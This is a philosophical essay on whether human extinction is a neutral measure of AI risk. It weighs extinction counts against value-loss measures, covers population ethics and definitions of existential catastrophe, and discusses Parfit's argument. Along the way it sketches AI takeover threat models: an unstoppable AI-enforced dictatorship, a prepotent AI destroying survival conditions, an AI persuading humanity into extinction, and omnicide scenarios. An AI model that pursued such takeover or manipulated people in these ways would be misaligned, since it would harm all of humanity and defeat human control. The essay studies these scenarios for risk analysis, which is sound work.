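# Is human extinction a value-neutral way to frame AI risk?

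## What the two ways of measuring AI catastrophe are

People who study whether advanced artificial intelligence might cause a disaster for humanity often express the risk as a probability, but they do not all mean the same event. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and he puts the chance of such a catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance that AI annihilates humanity above 95%. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about AI, but Ord's estimate also includes disasters that people survive, while Yudkowsky's covers only human extinction.

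Some writers on AI risk prefer to speak only of extinction because it seems to be the neutral way to state the risk. Everyone understands what it would mean for all humans to die, they reason, and nearly everyone is against it. Describing the risk as lost value requires a theory of what makes the future good, and people disagree about such theories. Whether extinction is a neutral measure depends on what each measure assumes.

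An extinction framing treats human extinction as the central example of an AI catastrophe and measures AI risk as the probability of extinction. A value-loss measure defines AI risk as the expected fraction of the future's value that AI would destroy. This is the average fraction destroyed across all possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

The two measures give very different results for an AI takeover that kills nobody. Suppose a small group controls the first AI system that can outwit everybody else, and uses it to watch the whole population and stop every revolt before it starts. Eight billion people go on living and having children under a dictatorship that never ends, in conditions barely better than no life at all. This outcome scores zero on the extinction framing but nearly as high as extinction on a value-loss measure.

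The two totals can be far apart. Suppose an analyst gives AI a 5% chance of killing everyone and a separate 10% chance of causing the dictatorship, which would destroy 90% of the future's value. The extinction figure is 5%. The value-loss figure is 5% × 100% for extinction plus 10% × 90% for the dictatorship, or 14%.

Versions of this case have shaped the field's definitions from the start. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagined the few people who control the first superintelligence choosing its goals and so permanently fixing the character of the world. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years through mass surveillance, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. An analyst who counts only extinctions must date that catastrophe to the eruption.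 Cotton-Barratt and Ord think most of the damage came earlier, when the regime took hold, and it is hard to disagree.

### Definitions of existential catastrophe

Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, defined it in 2002 as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted these outcomes into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, roughly a stage at which our successors have capacities far beyond ours. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow range of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation permanently drifts away from what we value. AI appears in two of these groups. A badly programmed superintelligence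 that annihilates humankind is a bang, and one that takes over the world and pursues faulty goals is a shriek.

Bostrom's 2013 definition now requires the extinction to be "premature" and changes the alternative to extinction to the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" makes it explicit that the definition depends on a value judgement.

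Ord gives the shortest definition, that an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divides such catastrophes into extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but most of the potential must be lost. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a forum post by Convergence Analysis that compares these definitions, proposes a small change, which is to specify "the vast majority" of the potential so that readers don't think Ord means all of it.

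Potential comes in degrees, which is a problem for any definition of catastrophe that treats its loss as all or nothing. If a regime takes over and leaves a slight chance of escape, it is unclear whether the catastrophe has happened. If we say it has and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent after all. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the takeover is one catastrophe, and a later event that removes the remaining chance of escape is another.

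This definition is close to a value-loss measure but, unlike that measure, has a threshold. An AI outcome that permanently removed 40% of the value of humanity's future would not be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, because much more than "very little" would remain. Yet a 10% chance of that outcome adds four percentage points to the value-loss figure. The difference would hardly matter if almost every likely future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026) reject that picture in *Beyond Existential Risk* and argue that people can do much to improve the long run by means other than preventing existential catastrophes.

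### Axiology and people who may never exist

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better or worse. Population axiology is the part that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Extinction almost inevitably raises a question of population axiology, because fewer people will ever exist if humanity dies out early than if it survives.

On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so never being born is no loss. The two views compare the following outcomes differently. In the first, the eight billion people now alive live out good lives, have no children, and humanity ends. In the second, the same people live equally good lives, and a hundred billion others follow them. If every life has a welfare of 50 units,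 the first outcome contains 400 billion units and the second 5.4 trillion, so the second is far better on the total view. On a person-affecting view, the first outcome is no worse than the second, because the eight billion fare equally well in both and the other hundred billion never exist in the first, so it is worse for nobody.

Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats it as controversial whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all. She writes that its badness follows quite naturally from the total view, but much less clearly from a person-affecting one. The dispute also extends beyond population axiology. Someone who gives relieving suffering strong priority over increasing happiness may doubt that extinction would be bad, and so may a convinced total utilitarian who thinks the harm humans do to other animals outweighs the good humans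 enjoy. But Greaves points out that extinction might also be enormously bad for reasons unrelated to total welfare.

### Five objections to the value-loss measure

These disputes supply the first of five objections to the value-loss measure. Defenders of the measure concede a fair part of several of them.

1. It needs a population axiology. Most of the value in a long future lies in lives that nobody has yet begun, and the measure yields no number until the analyst has decided how much such lives count. The dictatorship's high score depends on that decision too. A takeover would change who meets whom and who has children, so before long nearly everyone born under the regime would be a person who would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are even slightly worth living, then on a strict person-affecting view the takeover was worse for none of them, and the loss shrinks to the harm done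 to people alive at the start.

2. It needs a scale and a benchmark for full value. A fraction requires a zero and a whole. Greaves sets the zero at immediate, painless extinction; the whole is harder to fix. Let the dictatorship be worth 10 units, humanity's present prospects 100 in expectation, and the best achievable future 10,000. Measured against present prospects, the dictatorship loses 90% of the value and an ordinary free future worth 100 loses nothing. Measured against the best achievable future, the dictatorship loses 99.9% and the ordinary free future loses 99%, so that the two look almost alike. Writers do differ on this. Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure from expected value, and they read Bostrom's definition as a comparison with the most optimistic potential humanity could reach. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, thinks that a humanity that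 survives will probably get only "a small fraction" of the value it could have had. On his benchmark a very large loss is likely even if no catastrophe ever happens.

3. It must choose whose values to use. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, "value" refers to "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", which leaves open who "we" are. The rulers of a world theocracy would not describe their rule as a loss. Bostrom admits that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, though he thinks some would qualify on most reasonable interpretations. He also gives an example of how much the choice can matter. Suppose that a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive. Then, without a breakthrough in life extension or widespread use of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), even a smooth passage to a flourishing posthuman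 world would be an existential disaster if it came eighty years from now, because almost everyone now living would have died first. Bostrom leaves that problem unresolved.

4. It depends on guesses about the far future. Soon after a takeover, Greaves observes, nobody could be certain that it was permanent. Small differences in the guess have enormous effects. Suppose that the regime has a 1% chance of collapsing in any given century. It then lasts ten thousand years on average. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so if humanity would otherwise last that long, recovers fully after the collapse, and value is spread evenly over time, the regime destroys less than a hundredth of one per cent of the total. If the chance of collapse is zero, it destroys nearly everything. No evidence available at the time of the takeover could settle which of these is right.

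5. It trades present deaths against possible lives. Suppose that eight trillion people are still to come. A disaster that killed half of everyone alive today, and left the long run untouched, would then cost about a twentieth of one per cent of all the lives at stake. An analyst who cared only about the value-loss figure would accept those four billion deaths to avoid a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of losing the whole future. Many people find that monstrous. It is worth noticing, though, that the same disaster scores exactly zero on the extinction framing.

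Estimating the probability of extinction avoids most of these difficulties. An analyst can defend a figure of 5% without any view about unborn people, the best possible future or the stability of dictatorships. But nobody can tell from the figure alone how bad extinction would be, or why it should worry people more than other things AI might do.

### Three claims about extinction

People who frame AI risk in terms of extinction may be making up to three claims, and the argument that this framing is value-neutral is flawed if it doesn't distinguish between them.

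One claim is that extinction means, roughly, that no human beings remain. This definition can be descriptive, using no evaluative words, so that people with different values can agree on whether it is met, though who counts as human is a further difficulty. Anyone who only states a probability of extinction needs no more than this definition.

Another claim is that extinction is bad. Almost everyone still agrees with this, because most people picture a violent end with billions of early deaths, but fewer agree when the end is gentle. Bostrom acknowledged that his category of "bangs" implicitly assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. He wrote that if everyone stopped having children because it really was better not to exist, the result should not count as an existential disaster.

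The last claim, special badness, is that killing everyone is much worse than killing almost everyone, by more than the extra deaths can explain. Suppose one AI disaster kills all eight billion people, and another spares ten thousand, who rebuild. The death tolls differ by about one part in 800,000. Someone who thinks the first disaster is far worse must therefore appeal to something other than the death toll, most obviously the future that the survivors make possible. Appealing to that future may bring population axiology back into the argument.

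Some reasons for singling out extinction don't depend on it being especially bad. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer a value-based definition for theoretical work, but they still recommend saying "extinction risk" wherever the term fits, because everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon. This reason is about communication, so people can accept it whatever they think makes outcomes good or bad. It doesn't support the idea that preventing extinction should take priority over preventing a permanent dictatorship.

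### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of human extinction, uses the terms Going Extinct and Being Extinct to sort views about why extinction would be bad. Going Extinct is the process of dying out, and Being Extinct is the resulting state of no longer existing. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. A person may dread dying but feel nothing about being dead, or may dread both.

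Nearly everyone accepts that human extinction would be bad to the extent that Going Extinct involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will. On an equivalence view, which Torres holds with some qualifications, extinction would be bad only for these reasons. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad, however it comes about. Pro-extinctionists hold that Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, for example because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to the rest of nature. Most of them still condemn killing as a means to extinction. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, would accept extinction only if it came about because people chose not to have children.

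Torres illustrates the disagreement with a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. On almost all these views, the catastrophe gets worse as more people die. They differ on what happens to its badness when the last person dies. For equivalence theorists, it stops increasing, because no one is left to harm. For further-loss theorists, it jumps by an amount that depends on how much the lost future was worth. For pro-extinctionists, it decreases, though the outcome as a whole may still be terrible.

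The two views differ more clearly when nobody is killed. Suppose a superintelligent AI persuades everyone, by honest argument, to have no children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist has no objection, but a further-loss theorist may still regard the result as a colossal tragedy. If the AI instead murders everyone, both condemn it. The equivalence theorist can condemn it as strongly as anyone, because killing all eight billion people is the worst crime possible with today's population.

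This classification doesn't cover the permanent dictatorship, since nobody goes extinct under it. But a further-loss theorist might object to Being Extinct because of all the happy lives it rules out. The dictatorship rules out most of those lives too, so by the same reasoning it is nearly as bad. This theorist's case for singling out extinction therefore already rests on a judgement about lost value. A theorist who cares about the survival of the human species, or of the only known moral agents, could judge the dictatorship quite differently, since both survive under it.

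## The case for extinction as the neutral measure

A total utilitarian, an equivalence theorist and someone devoted to the survival of the species would rank AI catastrophes very differently, but all of them would want to stop an AI from killing everybody. Because of this overlap, people who favour the extinction framing want to state the risk in terms that all such people can accept, so that research and policy can go ahead while philosophers argue about what makes a future good.

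### Separating risk from ethics

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that defining risk as lost value always ties the study of existential risk to some group's values. They say the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines total utilitarianism with transhumanism (the view that there is value in people becoming posthuman) and strong longtermism (roughly, the view that we should often choose whatever has the best expected effects on the far future). They think the field's definitions still reflect those values.

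Cremer and Kemp's most telling example is Bostrom's 2013 typology, which counts any permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Technological maturity is the stage at which civilisation has about as much productive capacity and control over nature as is feasible. The typology therefore includes both a nuclear war that kills everyone next year and a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to deny that these outcomes are morally equivalent. Bostrom need not think they are equally bad, but it takes an unusual set of values to put them in the same category.

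Later definitions leave "value" or "potential" undefined, which makes them look more neutral, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that this helps. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp ask why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. They also argue that his plan for humanity is circular. Ord wants us to reduce existential risk to a low level before we hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what our potential is. But we can't tell whether the risk of losing our potential is low until we know what would count as losing it.

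The circularity is real, but we can recognise some terrible futures without knowing which future is best. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter and that most people would probably agree that we should avoid extinction. They expect much more disagreement about which futures are worth protecting.

They also cite figures to show how few people hold techno-utopian values. Under a quarter of philosophers in one survey identified as consequentialists, and 90% of respondents to a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association were men. But these figures don't show that only techno-utopians can use a value-loss measure, since an egalitarian could define "value" as equality and calculate a different number.

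Cremer and Kemp therefore propose dividing the subject into four parts. The study of catastrophic risks would cover how likely AI is to cause a global disaster and what would contribute to one. The study of extinction risks would cover how likely such disasters, or anything else, are to leave no humans alive. Extinction ethics would be about whether human extinction would be bad, and why. Existential ethics would be about which forms of society are good or bad, including how we should organise society now, so it would include the permanent AI dictatorship. Cremer and Kemp regard the two studies of risk as mainly scientific and the two branches of ethics as mainly philosophical. A scientist could then estimate the chance of extinction without first settling the ethical questions.

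This division would clear up at least one common mistake. Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. A separate figure for extinction would have given them the right number to quote.

### Why extinction may be easier to agree on

A similar argument comes from computer science. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, review 29 directions for technical research on AI and assess how each might help humanity survive. They focus on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general for two reasons, "relative concreteness, and agreeability". They think technical discussions go better when everyone has a definite, important outcome in mind, and that human survival is such an outcome.

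Critch and Krueger contrast this goal with building AI that provably benefits all of humanity. Proving benefit would require defining what benefits humanity, but people's preferences are ill-defined, changeable and often in conflict. Critch and Krueger suggest it may be easier to agree on which scenarios count as extinction, "or at least to agree upon the general goal of avoiding all such scenarios".

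That sentence contains two separate suggestions, that people agree on what counts as extinction and that they agree to avoid it. They could agree on the definition even if some of them welcomed extinction. They could also agree to avoid extinction while disputing a few borderline cases, such as a world in which only digital copies of human minds remain. A campaign or a research programme needs the agreement to avoid extinction, which is the only one of the two that is about values.

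Critch and Krueger argue that, on any widely acceptable definition of "benefit", an AI that benefits all of humanity should also preserve humanity's ability to avoid extinction. One researcher may want AI to make people as happy as possible and another may want it to protect their liberty, but both goals require humanity to survive. Avoiding extinction is therefore a minimum requirement shared by rival accounts of benefit.

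They define their technical terms using this minimum. An AI system is "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of humans could stop it. A prepotent system is "misaligned" if it would create conditions in which the human species can't survive. Survival depends on physical conditions such as oxygen, temperature and food supply. An engineer can ask whether a system threatens those conditions without having a view about what makes a good life.

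Under this definition, however, an unstoppable AI that kept eight billion people alive under a permanent dictatorship would not be misaligned. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that a different threshold might make sense in work that focuses less on human survival. They also warn that "human extinction" in their report sometimes has to mean involuntary extinction, because people might die out while always having the power to prevent it. Applying that qualification takes some judgement. If an AI talked everyone out of having children, observers could agree that humanity was dying out and still disagree about whether people had chosen it.

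### How researchers and campaigners use the word

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, executives and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks to whole societies. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists philosophers, economists, climate scientists and legal scholars among the signatories. Such a varied group is unlikely to share a single population axiology.

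The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives two reasons for publishing the sentence: people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared those concerns. Both are good reasons to publish something about extreme risks, but neither explains why the sentence uses "extinction" rather than "catastrophe". The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, came closer to explaining this when he told the *New York Times* that the sentence was short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise wrote that a very simple statement makes it easier to build a broad coalition.

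The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also helps keep the statement neutral. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Statement on AI Extinction* complained that nuclear war doesn't belong beside AI because it can't cause extinction, and that the sentence blurs the difference between extinction and lesser disasters. The complaint is fair if the aim was to single out extinction as uniquely terrible, but the blur lets more people sign. Signing didn't commit anyone to the view that extinction is bad in a special way, so someone who thinks killing everyone is worse than killing half of humanity only because more people die can endorse every word.

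Later campaigns have adopted the word "extinction" and relied on its authority. ControlAI, a non-profit, has briefed over 150 British parliamentarians on extinction risk from superintelligent AI since November 2024. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of Westminster and the devolved legislatures had signed its campaign statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins by citing the Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives who have called extinction from AI a global priority, and ends by asking for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A public petition, ControlAI's *Sign our open statement*, follows the same pattern and has more than 200,000 supporters. Neither text explains why extinction would be bad, and readers probably don't need an explanation.

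Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, that would take away every state's sovereignty and that could extinguish humanity (Browne, 2026). All governments should therefore be able to agree, in principle, to prohibit superintelligence. Rival governments need only share a fear of it to agree, even if their ideologies differ. But extinction is only one of the harms Browne lists. An AI dictatorship would also take away every state's sovereignty, so his argument also gives governments a reason to prevent one.

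### Definitions in recent research

Researchers have had to define the event more exactly. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is about "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. It sorts the possibilities by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, individuals or the AI itself. In its example of unintended omnicide, robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland because machines don't need food, and most of the remaining humans starve.

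Omnicide and extinction are different events. A disaster that killed almost everyone but spared ten thousand people would be an omnicide, though humanity might recover. If people stopped having children, humanity would go extinct without an omnicide. Critch and Tsimerman leave out falling birth rates because killings are more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is "a conceptual or moral failing". Choosing omnicide is therefore partly a judgement about urgency, and it sets aside gentle extinction, the most disputed kind.

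In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all meaningful influence over the future. Their main reason is that an argument that AI could wreck civilisation does not establish that it could kill every survivor, because humans live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees.

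Their definitions also support the claim that extinction is unusually easy to define. It has happened when no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. An analyst identifying an irreversible collapse has to decide which functions of civilisation matter and how much restoration would be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki write that identifying disempowerment requires normative judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

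Separate probabilities also let readers apply their own values. Suppose an analyst puts extinction at 5%, irreversible collapse at 4% and permanent disempowerment at 10%. A reader who cares only about survival can use just the first number. Someone who cares about all three can't add the numbers, because the outcomes may overlap. The chance of at least one could be anywhere from 10%, if the smaller risks fall entirely within the largest, to 19%, if no two ever occur together.

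Even with this measure, calling extinction "existential" involves a value judgement. Sienicki and Sienicki call it that because they assume that the end of the biological species would also end the relevant prospects for humanity's future. They say the classification would have to change if some successor could carry on those prospects.

### Agreeing on a goal without agreeing on reasons

The argument starts from the many reasons people have for opposing human extinction: the deaths, the lost generations, a religious duty, or love of what humans have made. To work together to prevent extinction, they need to agree on what it is and that they should prevent it, but not on why. Campaigners can therefore adopt the goal and leave the reasons unsettled.

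People often work toward the same goal for different reasons. Neighbours can build a flood wall together even if one wants to protect her children and another the price of his house. Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence for now. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed although he would have written a different statement. Soares wanted to avoid what Freud called the narcissism of small differences.

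This is a good argument for cooperating to prevent extinction, but it depends on agreement being as wide as its defenders suppose, which surveys could test. It also has two other weaknesses.

People who agree that extinction should be prevented may disagree once preventing it requires sacrifices. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Statement on AI Extinction* pointed out that pausing AI would lead to deaths among people now living, presumably because advanced AI might have cured ageing and disease. He argued that supporting a pause requires either a high estimate of the risk or some belief in utilitarianism or longtermism. Another commenter replied that about 2% of people die each year, so even someone who cares only about the living should accept a year's delay if it lowers the chance of doom by two percentage points.

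The true death rate is under 1% a year, about 60 million out of some eight billion people, which makes the reply stronger. On the very generous assumption that AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay is worthwhile to someone who counts only the living if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. For someone who also counts eight trillion future people equally, the threshold is less than a thousandth of a percentage point. If the delay would cut the risk by a tenth of a point, the first person should oppose it and the second should strongly favour it, yet both could have signed the 2023 statement in good faith.

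### Why choose this event?

The other weakness is that a descriptive definition doesn't explain why anyone selected the event it describes. "No living humans remain" and "no living wasps remain" are equally well defined, and neither contains evaluative words. We put only the first at the centre of AI policy because we care far more about it.

Defenders can reply that they chose extinction because nearly everyone opposes it, which is a fact about other people's values rather than a value of their own. I think Critch and Krueger could fairly say this, but the same reasoning applies to other outcomes. Nearly everyone also opposes an AI disaster that kills a billion people, and "at least a billion deaths" is just as descriptive as "extinction". Permanent tyranny is harder to define, but Cremer and Kemp themselves suggest that scholars begin by specifying dystopias that most theories of value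 would reject. If they can do that, the reasoning supports measuring a list of outcomes rather than extinction alone.

One advantage of extinction over the rest of the list is that its threshold isn't arbitrary. Researchers who study global catastrophes have to choose a cutoff, such as the death of 10% of humanity, and there is nothing special about 10%. Zero survivors is a natural place to draw a line. Critch and Krueger set aside lesser catastrophes for this sort of reason, to avoid digressions about what counts as one. A natural line is useful for measurement, but it gives us no reason to think that disasters suddenly become much worse at that point.

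### Greaves's doubts about descriptive definitions

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages. It might suit scientific settings that discourage openly evaluative language, and it might be easier for people with different values to share. Greaves isn't convinced by either reason.

On scientific language, she proposes keeping the concept evaluative and using it to choose which events deserve a separate, less value-laden analysis. For example, researchers could study whether AI might permanently lock in a regime, without including a judgement of that regime in their forecasts. This resembles Cremer and Kemp's division of labour, but it doesn't give extinction special status.

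Greaves thinks a descriptive definition changes what people disagree about without removing the disagreement. In the earlier example, an AI persuades everyone to have no children. If "existential catastrophe" means extinction, an equivalence theorist and a further-loss theorist will agree that one has happened but disagree about whether it was bad. If the term means an enormous loss of value, they will agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about whether this was one. Greaves finds neither definition clearly better for discussion.

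The descriptive definition does seem better for forecasting, because the two theorists can compare their probabilities of extinction and learn something about where they disagree on AI. But their original disagreement remains when they turn to what anyone should do about AI.

Greaves also explains how values can enter a descriptive definition unnoticed. A writer starts with an evaluative idea, such as a terrible loss, and replaces it with descriptive words that pick out the cases the writer thinks important. Her example is the requirement that a loss be permanent. If a sadist created an astronomical number of people this century and tortured them all, and life then returned to normal, this could destroy as much expected value as extinction, but the permanence requirement would exclude it. The writer might defend this by saying that nothing like it is a realistic concern, but someone with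 different beliefs about what is likely, or about what matters, would see a gap in the definition.

Using "extinction" as shorthand for the worst that AI could do also suits only a writer who fears little else from AI. Greaves adds that some people who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad are still likely to regard a totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. Those people would agree more easily on preventing the takeover than on preventing extinction.

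### Values inside the estimate

Cremer and Kemp write that risk analysis "will always be at least partly subjective and value-laden", and they don't claim that the probability of extinction is an exception. They think researchers can make the analysis more objective by defining terms precisely, stating their assumptions and, where possible, keeping the estimate separate from the ethics.

Cremer and Kemp also criticise how researchers look for extinction risks. Nobody has observed a human extinction, so analysts have to imagine how one might happen and judge which scenarios to take seriously. Cremer and Kemp think this favours AI over climate change, because speculative ways for AI to kill everyone are hard to rule out, while climate scientists have far more data to constrain their scenarios. They warn that a field looking for a single hazard able to kill everyone "will end up writing science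 fiction". They would rather ask how much a given process adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, including indirectly. That question still uses extinction as the measure, but it would lead researchers to study different hazards.

The same difficulty qualifies the claim that extinction is concrete, because although the outcome is concrete, the route to it may not be. Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* criticizes warnings about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control for describing no specific path to extinction, and so leaving readers alarmed with nothing to do. Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy partly to answer people who ask "But how?", and its five stories do describe paths. Such stories can show that a path is conceivable but not how likely it is, so two careful analysts could read all five and assign very different probabilities.

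Choosing remedies requires value judgments again. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's suggestion that preventing some catastrophes may require extreme surveillance and policing everywhere, which an authoritarian state could then take over. Whether to accept that risk depends on how bad tyranny is compared with extinction, a question that the separate study of extinction risk was supposed to leave to ethicists. Critch and Tsimerman offer no solutions in their paper because, they explain, most involve a balance between security and liberty, and any way of preventing omnicide requires somebody to hold the power to prevent it. They agreed that who should hold that power was a political question, and left it out.

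## The case that extinction is specially bad because of the future it destroys

Most people who think killing everyone is much worse than killing almost everyone point to the future that survivors could have had. The best-known version of this argument comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who was thinking about nuclear war.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks each is worse than the one before and asks which of the two differences is greater. He supposes most people would pick the difference between peace and the 99% war, a guess psychologists have since tested. Parfit thinks the difference between the 99% war and extinction is "very much greater".

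His reason is that most of human history may still be to come. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a day, everything so far would fill less than a second. The survivors of the 99% war and their descendants could still have that future.

Parfit expects two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the vast reduction in the possible sum of happiness. Other people see little value in a sum of happiness and care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called ideal goods, such as science, art and progress towards a wholly just world community. They would regret extinction because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries. Their argument doesn't require adding up welfare, but it still requires a view about what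 makes a future good. It also applies to more than extinction, since a permanent AI dictatorship would also end progress towards a just world.

Sidgwick had reached the utilitarian conclusion a century earlier. In *The Methods of Ethics* he found nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Nobody dies early in his example, so his objection must be to Being Extinct.

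Beckstead, Singer and Wage made the same case to a general audience in 2013. They write that extinction would probably involve billions of painful deaths, but that by far the worst thing about it is that there would be no future generations. They ask readers to imagine that the Toba supervolcano, which may have brought our ancestors close to extinction about 70,000 years ago, had killed them all. About 3,000 generations and 100 billion people would never have lived. They find it plausible that the deaths and suffering at the time would have been trivial by comparison.

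The example is persuasive partly because we are among the 100 billion people born since Toba, so we easily picture the eruption as a threat to actual people. Someone who thinks that never being born is no loss can be glad that humans survived and still insist that nobody would have missed out if humans had died out.

### How much weight the future needs

With a world population of 8 billion, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people, and killing the last 1% adds 80 million deaths. If only deaths count, killing the first 99% is 99 times as bad as killing the last 1%. To reverse that ranking, the lost future must count for more than 7.84 billion deaths, the difference between the two death tolls.

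The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people might still be born, assuming that humanity lasts another ten million years with a stable population and lifespans of about a century. Suppose that the surviving 1% would recover and have this whole future. Killing the first 99% causes 7.84 billion more deaths than killing the last 1%, but killing the last 1% also prevents those 500 trillion births. Killing the last 1% is therefore worse if the loss of each possible person counts for more than about 0.0016% of a death today, or roughly 1/64,000.

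Parfit's "very much greater" requires giving possible people more weight, though still not a lot. If they count about 0.16% as much as existing people, killing the last 1% is a hundred times as bad as killing the first 99%. If they count fully, it is about 63,000 times as bad.

These thresholds depend on the size of the future. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, asks whether preventing extinction is more like saving the 8 billion people alive today, the 80 billion who will live over the next ten generations, or the 625 quadrillion who, on one estimate, could ever be born. If extinction prevents 625 quadrillion births, each lost future person needs to count only about one eighty-millionth as much as a present death for the last 1% of deaths to be worse than the first 99%. If it prevents only 80 billion, each needs to count nearly 10% as much. A pessimist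 who expects humanity to die out within a few centuries anyway needs to care a good deal about future people to agree with Parfit.

De Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) also defend the argument in *The Point of View of the Universe*, on the assumption that future people count for much less than present ones. They say that someone who finds it more plausible to count only people who already exist, or will exist whatever we do, could be mistaken. That person should therefore give possible lives some value, perhaps 10% of the value of a present life. Even then, they argue, reducing the risk of extinction will often be highly cost-effective, provided we have some idea how to do it. On Sagan's figure, a 10% weight makes killing the last 1% of people over 6,000 times as bad as killing the first 99%.

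Equivalence theorists answer Parfit by giving possible people no weight at all, so it makes no difference to them how many future people there could be. A less obvious reply is to reject the multiplication's assumption that every extra person adds the same amount of value, however many there are already. Somebody could think that continuing human history matters as much as preventing 5 billion deaths, whether that history contains a trillion people or a quadrillion. Killing the last 1% would then count as 5.08 billion deaths, still fewer than the 7.92 billion from killing the first 99%. This person would disagree with Parfit about which difference is greater, despite caring enormously about the future.

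Parfit argues against such ceilings elsewhere in *Reasons and Persons*. He objects that a ceiling on the value of the quantity of happiness in any period would have no counterpart for suffering. As more people live, added suffering would keep making the outcome worse, while added happiness would eventually stop making it better. An enormous population in which almost everyone flourishes could therefore be bad overall because a tiny proportion suffer. Parfit calls this absurd, although people who prioritize reducing suffering may disagree.

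### Whether the survivors would recover

Parfit's comparison also needs the 99% war to leave most of the future intact. Let r be the share of humanity's original future that the survivors and their descendants would still have. The 99% war then costs 7.92 billion deaths and a share 1 − r of the future, while killing the last 1% costs 80 million deaths and the remaining share r. If each of Sagan's 500 trillion people has weight w, killing the last 1% is worse only if:

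(2r − 1) × w × 500 trillion > 7.84 billion

If r is 0.9, the required weight rises only slightly, to about 0.002%. If r is one half or less, no positive weight is enough, because caring more about the future makes killing the first 99% worse by at least as much as it makes killing the last 1% worse.

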